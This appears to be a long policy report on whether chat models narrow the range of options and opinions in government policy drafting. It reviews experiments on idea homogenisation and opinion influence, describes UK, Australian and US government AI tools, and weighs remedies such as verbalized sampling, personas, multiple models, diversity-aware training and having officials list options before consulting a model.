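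Outside the laboratory, *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening in the AI Era*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compares personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after chat models became widely available. The wording became more varied while the ideas became more alike, even though applicants compete for places, as councils do for funds, and have good reason to stand out. A comparison over time can't rule out other explanations, such as changes in who applied or what they thought admissions staff wanted. But the pattern suggests that a search for repeated phrases could miss convergence in ideas.

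### When a model's ideas add variety

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, got the opposite result in an experiment with 844 volunteers from 48 countries. Each volunteer read example uses for an everyday object, like a tyre or a shoe, ranked them by creativity and then suggested a new use. In the control condition, all the examples came from people, mostly previous participants in the same chain. In the other conditions, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) wrote a few or many of the examples, with or without a label saying so. Chains restarted after 20 people.

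Without AI, ideas grew more alike as each chain went on, because people were influenced by those before them. This didn't happen when many of the examples came from ChatGPT, and the ideas as a whole ended up more varied than the control group's. Including only a few AI examples had little or no effect. The researchers concluded that AI made ideas "different, not better", since the ideas were no more original on average when scored by a model trained on human ratings.

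This experiment differs from the others in two ways that could explain the result. Participants saw ChatGPT's ideas mixed in with human ones and then had to write their own answers; they didn't prompt ChatGPT and couldn't paste in its text. They were also compared with people who were already copying one another, whereas Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers worked separately.

A simple calculation shows how both results could be right. Suppose a share $q$ of the ideas in a pile of drafts comes from a model. Let $a$ be the chance that two of the model's ideas match, $b$ the chance that two human ideas match, and $c$ the chance that one of each does. The chance that two ideas drawn at random from the pile match is then

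$$q^2a+2q(1-q)c+(1-q)^2b$$

The table uses invented figures to compare officials who work separately ($b$ = 10%) with officials who have all read one another's drafts ($b$ = 40%). In both cases, the model is repetitive ($a$ = 50%) and its ideas seldom match people's ($c$ = 5%).

| Share of ideas from the model | Officials working separately | Officials who read one another's drafts |
|---|---|---|
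| None | 10% | 40% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 40% | 14% | 25% |
| 70% | 28% | 30% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

Among officials who work separately, light use of the model does not narrow the range of ideas. When the model supplies 40% of their ideas, the range narrows modestly. That is roughly the share of key points that models supplied in the essays Padmakumar and He studied. This may be why people who write with a model converge so much less than models do on their own. If officials already think alike, the same model widens the range until they rely on it for most of their ideas.

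Experiments give some support to advocates' hope that models can cure groupthink, but only if the team has already converged and the model's ideas differ from the team's. The second condition is doubtful if the model was trained on the same reports the team has read. The results may also not carry over to policy drafting, because many of Ashkinaze and colleagues' volunteers came from a newsletter for creative professionals, and all were free to suggest whimsical ideas about tyres.

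### Moving opinions without narrowing them

A model may change what officials believe separately from what they write, and experiments on opinion test the effect on belief. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, a third got suggestions from a version of GPT-3 with hidden instructions that steered it towards praise, and a third got suggestions from a version steered towards criticism in the same way.

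Participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side their assistant favoured. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group, and the critical assistant moved opinion the other way by a similar amount. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves. The effect on their posts was smaller but still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on the task, so haste explains only part of it. Even among people who disagreed with their assistant, only 30% said that its suggestions were unbalanced.

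The same group has since repeated the exercise with newer models and more contested subjects, in two experiments with 2,582 people (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). People who wrote about standardised testing in schools with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position it was biased towards than people who wrote alone (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Reading the assistant's arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Opinions shifted even among the people, about 30%, who accepted none of the suggestions. In the second experiment, on subjects including the death penalty and fracking, the researchers had recorded each person's views weeks earlier, so they could see individuals' views change.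 Warning people about the bias beforehand made no difference. Both experiments measured only short-term effects.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2025) came closer to policy by including a task in which people divided a public budget. Participants who talked with a chatbot with a liberal or conservative slant became more likely to make decisions that matched that slant, even when it ran against their own party's politics.

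All these researchers made their models biased on purpose, to see whether influence was possible. An ordinary chat model that sets out both sides of the housing benefit freeze and recommends a careful review would presumably influence people less. A shift in the average also doesn't mean that opinions have narrowed. Jakesch and colleagues' two assistants moved people in opposite directions, so participants probably ended up further apart overall. *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, in Science News, raises the possibility that one biased model could sway a whole population, but that requires most people to use the same model, or models with the same leaning, and to get the same view from them, which wouldn't happen if the model flattered each user's existing opinion.

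Even when people use the same model, their views don't necessarily converge. Suppose officials rate their support for ending the freeze from 1 to 5, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and the model's position is 4. If everyone moves a fifth of the way towards the model, the average rises to 3.2 and the standard deviation falls to 0.96. If everyone instead moves up by 0.2, the average also rises to 3.2, but the standard deviation stays at 1.2. The main results of these experiments are differences in averages, which would be the same in both cases.

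### What a trial with officials would need to measure

None of these experiments specifically recruited policy professionals. The participants were mostly freelance writers, students, newsletter readers, and members of the public who take part in online studies. Officials know more about their subject and have to defend their advice to colleagues and ministers, which could make them more resistant to a model's suggestions or more drawn to safe ones. There is little research on which is more likely. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) is, as far as its researchers know, the first experiment to vary what people stand to gain when they write with generative AI.

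A trial could give officials the same brief on rough sleeping and ask them to privately list options and rate their support for each before opening any tool. The organisers would then randomly assign them to finish the work with no model, with one shared model, or with models from several suppliers. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, two more groups could use the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) and preference-tuned versions of a single open model, a comparison that Padmakumar and He could not make.

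Housing specialists would sort the options blind, as in the proposed experiment on training stages. They would need to count the distinct options both for each official and across equal-sized groups of officials, because Anderson and colleagues' results suggest that the first number can rise while the second falls. Records of each session would show which options the model introduced and which of their own the officials dropped. The organisers would also have to follow the lists through discussion with colleagues to the shortlist, since an option that is dropped along the way would not help a minister. For opinions, they would compare the spread and average of officials' private ratings before and after.

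Such a trial would need about 140 officials in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one in the meta-analysis. It would probably need more, because the similarity scores of drafts in the same pile depend on one another. If the effects of using a model persist, officials in the group without a model who normally use one every day would still tend to propose the options it suggests most often, and the trial would underestimate the narrowing. A second brief some weeks later, with no tools for either group, would help show whether the effects persist.

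## Where models enter officials' drafting

A realistic trial would give officials a model at the steps where they already use one. Government documents and press reports show officials using models mainly to summarise documents and improve prose, and contain much less about how often officials ask for policy options. When the FDA, a British trade union, surveyed more than 2,000 civil service managers in 2025, nearly two in three had used AI. *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* (Bowie, 2026) reports that nine in ten of those users described only basic administrative tasks, such as managing meetings. Surveys may miss some use, though. A senior official told Bowie that many civil servants use ChatGPT on their own phones.

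### The tools and the firms behind them

Britain's best-known tool was Redbox, an assistant the government built so that officials could use commercial chat models with sensitive documents. By February 2025 it had about 2,000 users in the Cabinet Office, 10 Downing Street and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to *DSIT - Redbox*, which the department published that April. Users could choose among versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini. The developers put "the thinnest possible wrapper" around these models because detailed instructions had too often led to confusing answers. If a model tended to suggest the same few options, Redbox would have passed them on to officials largely unchanged.

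The central team retired Redbox in December 2025. By then the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) had turned its own copy into a separate tool, now called DBT Assist. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes a move from open-ended chat towards tools for particular jobs, including one that checks submissions, the papers officials send to ministers for a decision. Published evidence lags well behind these changes. The department's evaluation of its first Redbox trial (*Redbox@DBT trial*, 2026) came out 18 months after the trial ended, when the original Redbox had already been retired.

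The largest British trial used Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial product that then ran on OpenAI's models. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 government employees had access from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Ministers told MPs that the aims included greater satisfaction at work and less effort, according to UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025). IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day and that 82% did not want to go back to working without it. An official who saved time by accepting the first few options on a list would have improved both results.

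Most of these tools depend on a few suppliers. A freedom of information request showed that three other British government tools, Consult, Lex and Parlex, used OpenAI's GPT models, according to The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* (2025). Microsoft products dominated in Australia, where many officials used Copilot or OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud service. Two governments can therefore put the same question to the same firm's models, which worries critics of monoculture. The British government pays for models as it uses them, which lets it switch suppliers.

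### Reading the evidence

Summarising is the best-documented use. Redbox processed 7,000 documents in February 2025, including policies and grant evaluations. Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes, had its first live test that month, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* reports that the Scottish government has since used Consult for a consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, and officials in London for a plan on digital inclusion. US agencies use AI to categorise public comments on proposed rules, according to ProPublica.

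The method used to summarise documents can change what evidence an official sees. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge tested this on 63 United Nations documents about AI. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes the four methods they compared. Five experts read the documents closely, and a statistical program looked for words that tend to occur together. An analyst following a written protocol used a customised version of GPT-4 in a chat window, and a script sent each document to a GPT model.

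| Method | Passage labels produced | Themes | Quotations to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical program | None | 14 rough topics | No |
| Analyst with customised GPT-4 | 713 | 12, which people built from the labels | Yes |
| Automatic script | 473 | 57, which the researchers had reduced to 9 | Yes |

All four methods found the same broad subjects, such as human rights and security. The experts also noticed implicit relationships and unstated assumptions in the texts, while the models missed important context. The number of themes depended heavily on people's choices. The script analysed each document separately, so its 57 themes overlapped, and the researchers wrote the criteria for merging them. Turobov and Coyle conclude that the people who write those criteria determine which themes exist.

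A housing consultation could lose an option this way. Suppose two small charities tell a ministry that people refuse hostel beds because hostels don't take dogs. A script might record this as a separate theme, and the next pass might merge it into "quality of accommodation". An official reading only the merged themes would see a demand for better hostels and might never think of allowing dogs. This could happen even if the model had read every response correctly. Keeping the quotations with each theme would make the loss easy to reverse, which is why Turobov and Coyle want departments to keep a written protocol for every analysis that uses a model. Their test used a 2024 model and formal UN texts, so it can't show how often a newer tool such as Consult loses a proposal from the public.

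### Suggesting options

The strongest evidence that officials ask models for options comes from Australia. Between November 2024 and January 2025, researchers from UNSW Canberra interviewed 37 senior public servants from 22 state, territory and federal agencies. *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (Hart, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials used Copilot or ChatGPT to get a preliminary sense of an issue, its risks and possible solutions. Some used more specialised tools for analysing policy problems. One official paid for a ChatGPT subscription and used it on a personal iPad without explicit permission.

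These interviews show that the practice exists, but not how common it is or whether any option from a model reached a minister. The researchers looked for people who knew about AI in policy work and found some of them through referrals, so their sample probably has a larger share of enthusiasts than a typical department.

Politicians also ask chatbots for ideas directly. *Technology minister asks ChatGPT for policy advice* (Stacey, 2025) reports that Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why British businesses were not adopting AI. In August 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often used chatbots for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether to think the complete opposite. With the second question, he was asking the model to depart from the usual answer. Nobody has published the replies he received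 or shown that they changed a policy.

The published evidence on Singapore consists mostly of product descriptions. The Institute for Government cites the Singapore government's account of Pair Chat, an assistant based on ChatGPT that helps officials write emails, do research and generate ideas. A second tool, Ideathon, draws on several models and lets users adjust how creative its answers are. These features suggest that Ideathon's designers wanted users to see varied ideas, but we can't tell from a product description how often officials use it or whether the ideas differ.

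Much of the British evidence at this step also consists of demonstrations. At a civil service festival in November 2024, presenters had Redbox analyse a document about problems with the National Grid and summarise ideas for improving it from a report by Ofgem, the energy regulator. The ideas came from people at Ofgem. According to the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, an official has also built prototypes that let users explore options as a game, and a system that scans world news for unusual policies abroad. The scanner could widen a longlist because it looks for recent examples instead of relying on what a model tends to suggest. Its builder warns that experts must review the results before policymakers see them.

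The Institute for Government says models give "standard" answers because people have written little about the newest developments in a field, and much of what exists appeared after a model's training ended. The second problem has become less serious now that tools such as DBT Assist can search the web. But a search still won't find what nobody has written down, such as the Institute's example of how hospital staff game the current rules.

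### Writing the text

Officials use models to write, mostly to improve existing text. Redbox's users turned rough notes into sentences, changed the tone of documents and shortened speeches. In the business department's separate 1,000-licence trial of Copilot, people who used it for written tasks tended to be more satisfied than those who tried to make slides, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot*. The trial found time savings but no improvement in productivity. When officials supply the content, using the same model probably reduces variety in their wording more than in their policies.

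When officials request a complete draft, the model also chooses the content. Some of the Australian officials used Copilot to write a first draft of a policy brief. ProPublica reported in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation planned to go much further.

The previous month, a presenter had shown Google's Gemini to more than 100 of the department's employees. Someone in the audience suggested a topic, the presenter typed in keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that announces a new regulation. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the regulation itself. Attendees recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing rules. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later told colleagues that a draft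 should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough".

If officials give a model only a topic, it chooses an approach and drafts the proposal in one step, without anyone drawing up a longlist. Officials then see a single worked-out proposal, which makes it harder to compare alternatives than if they had a list. By the time of the report, the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, according to an employee briefed on it, but had not published the rule. That draft is the only evidence of real use at this scale, alongside a demonstration and a plan.

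### Trying a draft on stand-ins

Officials have begun to test drafts on models as well as on people. DBT Assist's submissions checker is already in use, and a policy adviser told Dennen and Chernbumroong that it challenges the clarity of an argument and its evidence, like "an independent pair of eyes". This check is useful, but a submission can argue clearly for supported housing and still leave out Housing First.

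Other tools simulate the people who will react to a policy. *Civil servants turn to AI ministers to test policy plans*, a gossip column by Steerpike in The Spectator, reports that by May 2025 officials from the Home Office, the Department for Education and the Cabinet Office had signed up for software that imitates senior politicians. The company, Nostrada.ai, builds each imitation from a politician's speeches in parliament, press quotes and social media posts. The column does not show that any of the officials tested a real draft. According to Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, a company that simulates public audiences has found Whitehall "a hard sell".

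A model that imitates a minister could narrow options even if it were accurate, because it can only extrapolate from what the minister has already said in public. If an official drops Housing First because the model predicts the minister would dislike it, the minister never gets the chance to be persuaded. When models imitated the public in the US rulemaking study, they missed most of what real commenters said.

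### What stands between a draft and a decision

The official who edits the draft is the first check on it, but can notice a missing option only if they already know about it. The Institute for Government points out that junior officials have traditionally gained such knowledge by gathering evidence and turning it into proposals, work that models now do quickly. Urban (2025), in *Policy professionals may face a skills gap in AI-augmented future*, adds that British officials often change jobs too quickly to build expertise. As officials rely more on models, fewer of them may be able to spot what a model left out.

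Senior officials and ministers review the draft next. They usually ask how the drafters reached their conclusion, and a minister who has met a charity or visited a hostel may ask why an option is missing. The Institute expects models to help ministers learn about a topic and challenge officials, though it fears that some ministers will become attached to superficial talking points. The check is also less independent if a minister gets a second opinion from the model that helped write the draft. Suppose three people review a list of options, and each has a 30% chance of noticing that Housing First is missing. If they judge separately, there is a 66% chance that at least one notices. If two of them rely on the same model and accept its omission, only the third can notice, and the chance falls to 30%.

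New regulations in Britain also go through the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that reviews departments' assessments of costs and benefits. Its opinions cover how a department identified its options, so it is one of the few formal checks against too narrow a range of options. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2025) has considered letting a model learn the standards the committee applies in practice, and letting departments get feedback from a model before they submit an assessment. It asks whether the first would improve analysis or just teach the model to reproduce house style more convincingly. The second could have a similar effect on departments if they learned which set of options passes and offered it every time. Spending programmes such as those for rough sleeping do not normally go to the committee.

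Consultation is the check most likely to reveal a missing option, because it reaches people who know different things and have a reason to complain. But it usually comes after ministers have settled on a preferred approach, so a charity's alternative has to compete with a proposal that already has a budget and a minister's support. If officials use a model to sort the responses, the alternative could also be lost when the model merges themes.

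Lawyers sometimes check whether officials have set out alternatives. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against Haringey council in London, which had consulted residents on cutting council tax support without mentioning other ways to cover the shortfall, such as raising council tax or using reserves. The ruling concerned alternatives the council had rejected, so it offers little protection for an option nobody considered.

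In 1983 the US Supreme Court overturned the Department of Transportation's decision to drop a car safety requirement, partly because the department had not considered requiring airbags alone. The court did not expect agencies to consider every conceivable alternative, but its ruling gives lawyers reviewing a draft rule a reason to ask about the obvious ones. The department now plans to draft rules with Gemini, after losing more than 100 attorneys since President Trump returned to office.

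Parliament can notice a missing option but often has limited power to add it. British MPs can propose amendments that fall within a bill's scope, but they normally have to accept or reject secondary legislation as it stands. Many spending programmes need no new law. Select committees can examine any policy, though often only once it is under way. The probation reform that Gilbert describes had been running for two years when the Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, warned in 2016 that the payment model could not work.

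### What official guidance warns about

Official guidance deals mainly with faults an official can find in a single answer. The UK government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, last updated in January 2024 and since replaced, told officials never to enter sensitive information into public tools and to check answers for bias and misinformation. It ruled out using public chatbots to write a paper on a policy change, but only because the request would reveal the government's plans. The ten principles in the government's *AI Playbook* of February 2025 cover matters such as security, lawful use, human control and skills, and none concerns variety.

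The 2024 guidance came closest to addressing the problem when it told officials to consider what context a tool might have missed and not to use it as their only source on any topic. An official who followed that advice might well find Housing First. But the guidance also warned that answers can mislead because a tool may respond differently to the same question. That warning is sensible for facts, but for policy options it could lead an official to trust a model more because it always returns the same list.

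The Australian officials had similar worries about errors, bias, control over data, cost and environmental damage. Some added that a model trained on a government's own records could reinforce past policies that had treated groups such as First Nations people unfairly. This concern applies to narrowing as well as bias, since a model trained on old policy papers would tend to suggest old policies. Hart and colleagues note in their summary that some complex problems need solutions that cannot emerge from what governments have done before.

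## Whether prompts, other models or working methods restore the range

Official guidance contains little about variety, but officials can ask a model for less usual ideas without permission. Offices can also combine assistants, developers can change how they train models, and departments can change the order in which people work. Each of these methods is worthwhile only if it adds usable options and an official with a deadline would bother with it.

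### Asking for something unusual

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor on 15 models, across 12 subjects. One asked for a "creative" metaphor. Another told the model to think of what most language models would write and then do something different. The strongest told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

All five rewordings produced more varied answers than the plain request, as measured by embeddings, in 80% to 92% of comparisons. The ideas changed much less. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of answers that the model could not classify also roughly doubled, and those answers could contain new ideas or nonsense.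 Nobody rated the quality of the answers.

An official who adds "be creative" would therefore probably see supported housing a little less often and get livelier prose, but could not count on new options. Saying what should differ works better. When models were asked for different viewpoints or different central claims on policy questions, they produced many more arguments, though still only about half of the arguments that people had made. Such a request takes ten seconds to type, so the main obstacle is remembering to make it. An office could build it into its drafting tool, at least for prompts that ask for options.

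### Asking for answers with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues developed a more elaborate request called verbalized sampling. The official asks for five ways to reduce rough sleeping, each with its probability, and tells the model to pick them at random from the full range of possible answers. To get rarer options, the official adds that each must have a probability below 0.10. Once the model has answered, the official can ask for five more.

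The theory is that a tuned model always gives its most typical reply, but which reply is most typical depends on the request. A request for one option gets the most typical option, and a request for a list gets a typical list. Zhang and colleagues argue that a request for a set of answers with probabilities should get a reply that resembles the spread of answers the model learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in this way, its stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. When they asked directly for a state, they mostly got California and Texas.

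Later work supports the idea that models can describe a wider range of answers than they produce. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the failure in its title to post-training. *CogGym* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with people on a large set of psychology experiments. The model's estimates of how human answers were distributed matched the real distributions much more closely than its own repeated answers did.

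In the earlier example, the model tuned with a $\beta$ of 0.25 suggested ending the benefit freeze about once in 250 answers, so an official who asked five times would have a 2% chance of seeing that option. Before tuning, it made up a tenth of the model's answers. If the tuned model can still describe its earlier shares, one request could bring out all four options.

Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests in tests on poems, stories and jokes. On questions with at least 20 correct answers, it also produced more of those answers than other prompts did, with almost no errors. But officials usually ask for a list, so it is fairer to compare verbalized sampling with a plain request for a list. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

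| | One answer per request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling still ranked first, but for jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. Jokes were the shortest of the three and perhaps the most like a list of options.

The method may also lower quality. Zhang and colleagues found that the basic version lowered it somewhat, though less in larger models, and that versions with step-by-step reasoning or several rounds avoided the loss. *Creative Priming* (2026) tested the method on newer models and found that a judge's score fell from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4. Nobody appears to have tested the method on policy options.

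A busy official could easily paste in the prompt but might misread the probabilities. A probability of 0.05 describes how often such an answer would come up, not whether the policy would work. An option can be rare because few people have thought of it or because most who considered it thought it was bad, and the official still has to find out which.

### Why personas helped with stories but not with regulations

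*Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's story experiment with one change. A model invented ten characters who differed in cultural background, thinking style, hobbies and favourite genres. GPT-4o then wrote 30 adventure plots as each character. People who asked for help received plots drawn at random from all 300.

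The 97 stories in the analysis were about equally varied with and without AI help. On a scale where identical stories would score 100, the average similarity was 90.7 for people without AI ideas, 90.1 for those who could have one idea and 90.3 for those who could have five. The sample was small, but the 95% confidence intervals around Wan and Kalman's results exclude increases in similarity as large as the 0.87 and 0.72 points that Doshi and Hauser found.

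But the experiment had no group that received ordinary AI ideas, so the comparison depends on an older study that used a different model. Wan and Kalman also moved eight people who never asked for an idea into the unaided group, which weakens the random assignment. They report an average similarity of only 0.20 between different characters' plots, which is hard to believe because independent human stories scored about 0.91 with the same embedding model. The evidence from the finished stories is more convincing than that from the plots.

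Personas widened the range of ideas far less in comments on US regulations. Spangher and colleagues found that a persona changed the side a model took much more than the points it made. They suggest that this is due to the language of the task. A proposed rule is full of section numbers and defined terms, which may lead the model to write like lawyers and agency staff, whatever character the prompt describes. They did not test this, but an official could easily do so by describing the problem to the model in everyday words and leaving out the draft rule.

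A simpler explanation is that a story plot cannot be wrong. If a character likes gardening, the model can vary the plot by adding a garden. But a useful comment from a hostel worker depends on what happens in hostels, and telling the model to write as a hostel worker does not supply that information. Giving GPT-5 facts from other public comments made its claims more realistic but lowered the share of the public's claims that it reproduced from 37.8% to 28.6%.

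The variety in Wan and Kalman's study also came from giving different people different characters' ideas. Plots from the same character were very alike, with an average similarity of 0.92. If forty officials all chose the persona of a "senior housing expert", they would probably lose that variety. A ministry could assign a different persona to each council, but for technical policy, sending each council different evidence, such as case notes from a local hostel, would work better.

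### What a second assistant adds

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), people wrote two short essays, one argumentative and one creative, in about five minutes each. Some had no AI help, some had one general assistant (either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), and others had both models at once, each with its own role. On argumentative essays, for instance, one model raised counterarguments while the other dealt with logic and evidence. The researchers assigned the roles to the models at random.

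| | No AI | One assistant | Two assistants with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points across writers | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Gain in essay quality (five-point scale) | – | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Writers with one assistant had significantly more similar ideas than writers with none, while writers with two assistants did not. But the difference between one assistant and two fell just short of significance (p = .065), and all the differences in similarity were tiny. Of the 419 people recruited, only 247 passed the checks and wrote two usable essays. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of the rest were automated.

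The experiment also changed both the number of firms supplying the models and the roles the models played. One model playing both roles might have done as well, and two models without roles might have had no effect. Testing further groups with each of those arrangements would show which change mattered. If the roles alone produced the benefit, an office could get it from the model it already pays for.

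Models from different firms often give similar answers, so adding a second firm's model may add little. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, asked 18 open models for as many answers as possible to each of about 1,000 open-ended questions from real users. They kept the distinct answers, added up their quality scores and divided the total by the highest that a set of the same size could reach. The best single model scored 23.8%. Taking half the answers from each of the two best models raised the score to 25.6%, but on a smaller set of questions it lowered the score from 47.0% to 45.6%.

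Choosing the best model separately for each question would have reached 33.0%, but that requires already having every model's answers. When Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict the best model from the question alone, it reached 26.3% on held-out questions. An official choosing between Claude and Gemini by instinct would presumably do worse. The quality scores came from a reward model. Such models tend to favour common arguments, so the measure may undervalue unusual answers from a second model.

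Pooling models looked better in the newspaper debates that Kim and colleagues studied. When asked for variety, five models together recovered 73.9% of the human arguments, and each alone recovered about half. If their omissions had been unrelated, two models would have recovered 75% and five would have recovered 97%, so the five covered roughly as many arguments as two independent models would. Some arguments may also be hard for any model to find, which would make the models' omissions overlap in the same way. In the longer *Boston Review* forums, the five together recovered only 63.1%. Pooling also meant five times as many essays, and the study did not test whether that many essays from one model would have done as well.

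A second model can add usable options, but fewer than one might expect from a different brand. Using two models also takes effort. In Kumar and colleagues' study, people with two assistants felt overwhelmed or confused more often than people with one, and found the help less useful. An office that wants the extra options should have someone merge the lists and remove duplicates before a drafter sees them.

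### Changing the training

Developers could make variety part of what they train for. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, noticed that the usual penalty in preference tuning does two jobs. It can be split into two terms:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = H(\pi,\pi_0)-H(\pi)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the tuned model spreads its answers widely, and the cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_0)$ is high when it gives answers that the starting model seldom gave. With the usual penalty, a developer who wants more variety has to raise $\beta$, which also keeps the tuned model closer to the starting model.

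Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight. Training maximises the average reward plus $\alpha H(\pi)$ minus $\beta H(\pi,\pi_0)$, and the best solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, this is ordinary preference tuning. The table shows the results for the earlier housing example, with the same rewards and $\beta$ fixed at 0.25.

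| Option | Starting share | α = 0.25 (ordinary tuning) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported housing | 40% | 85% | 61% | 43% |
| Housing First | 30% | 9% | 19% | 24% |
| Work with prison leavers | 20% | 6% | 16% | 22% |
| Ending the benefit freeze | 10% | 0.4% | 4% | 11% |

The options stay in the same order, but the less popular ones reappear. This is like raising the temperature for whole answers. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, so one badly chosen token can ruin a sentence, and in Slocum and colleagues' examples a high setting soon produced gibberish.

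They tested the method on Mistral 7B, a small open model, with 16 answers to each of 500 requests. It balanced variety and quality better than DPO at higher temperatures on all nine combinations of measures. The gains were smaller on the measure most relevant to this report, a language model's judgment of how much the answers differed in content and ideas. That measure fell again at the highest settings.

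The drawbacks of more varied output appeared most clearly in mathematics. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and the more varied models were less likely to be right on a single attempt. Variety helped on hard problems when the models had many attempts. With 128 attempts at the hardest school-level problems, Soft Preference Learning beat standard DPO by 10%. A ministry reading bids from forty councils could benefit from that variety, while an official who asks once is more likely to get a worse answer.

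The method is also limited because it changes only the preference-tuning stage. If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has already removed most of the variety, the tuned model has less to spread its answers over. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) deals with SFT, and reports that further fine-tuning can move models that are too repetitive or too varied towards a chosen target, but nobody has such a target for policy options.

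No major developer appears to have announced a current model trained by either method. Unlike prompting, such a model would give officials the benefit without any effort on their part. Until then, a government that buys models in bulk could ask suppliers how many distinct, usable options their models give on a set of test questions.

### Listing options before opening the model

Departments can also change when people use the model. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people generate ideas for a writing task, some with a language model from the start and others only after thinking alone. Those who used the model from the start produced fewer original ideas and felt less confident in their own creativity. The programming students who thought of their own ideas before turning to Copilot also produced more varied work, though they had chosen to work that way.

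For a longlist, each official would spend ten minutes writing down options alone and send them to a colleague before anyone used a model. The group would then ask the model what the combined list lacked. The model could still add research that nobody in the group had read, but its suggestions would no longer be everyone's starting point. Writing alone first also preserves ideas that draw on what only one person knows, and it means unusual options have someone to support them.

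This remedy is the most likely to add options that no model would suggest, but it is also the easiest to skip when a deadline is close. A manager who wants the lists will probably have to ask for them explicitly and refuse to start the meeting without them.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A department can ask someone to argue against a draft. Teams with a devil's advocate have made better decisions than teams left to free discussion, but a sincere dissenter seems to work better still. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that groups came up with more and better solutions when they heard a sincere dissenter than when someone argued the same position as an assigned role. This held even when the group knew that the devil's advocate really held the assigned view.

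In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) similarly found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option. They studied 201 employees and managers, some from public bodies, in groups of three. In some groups everyone preferred the same option, and in others one person disagreed. Some of the groups also used a devil's advocate.

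A chat model told to attack a draft is playing devil's advocate, and the people using it know that. One writer in Kumar and colleagues' study complained that ChatGPT "just kept suggesting counterarguments", which was the role the researchers had given it. Such objections are still worth having, because they take a minute to get and may expose a weak argument. But they are objections to the option already in the draft, so a model attacking a supported housing scheme may improve the scheme without proposing Housing First.

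A sincere dissenter is harder to find at short notice, and a junior official may not want the role. The private lists would help, since they show who preferred another option before the group settled on its answer. If nobody did, the department could invite a charity such as Crisis to comment while the longlist is still open. That takes longer than prompting a model, but it brings in someone who already wants the minister to choose a different option.
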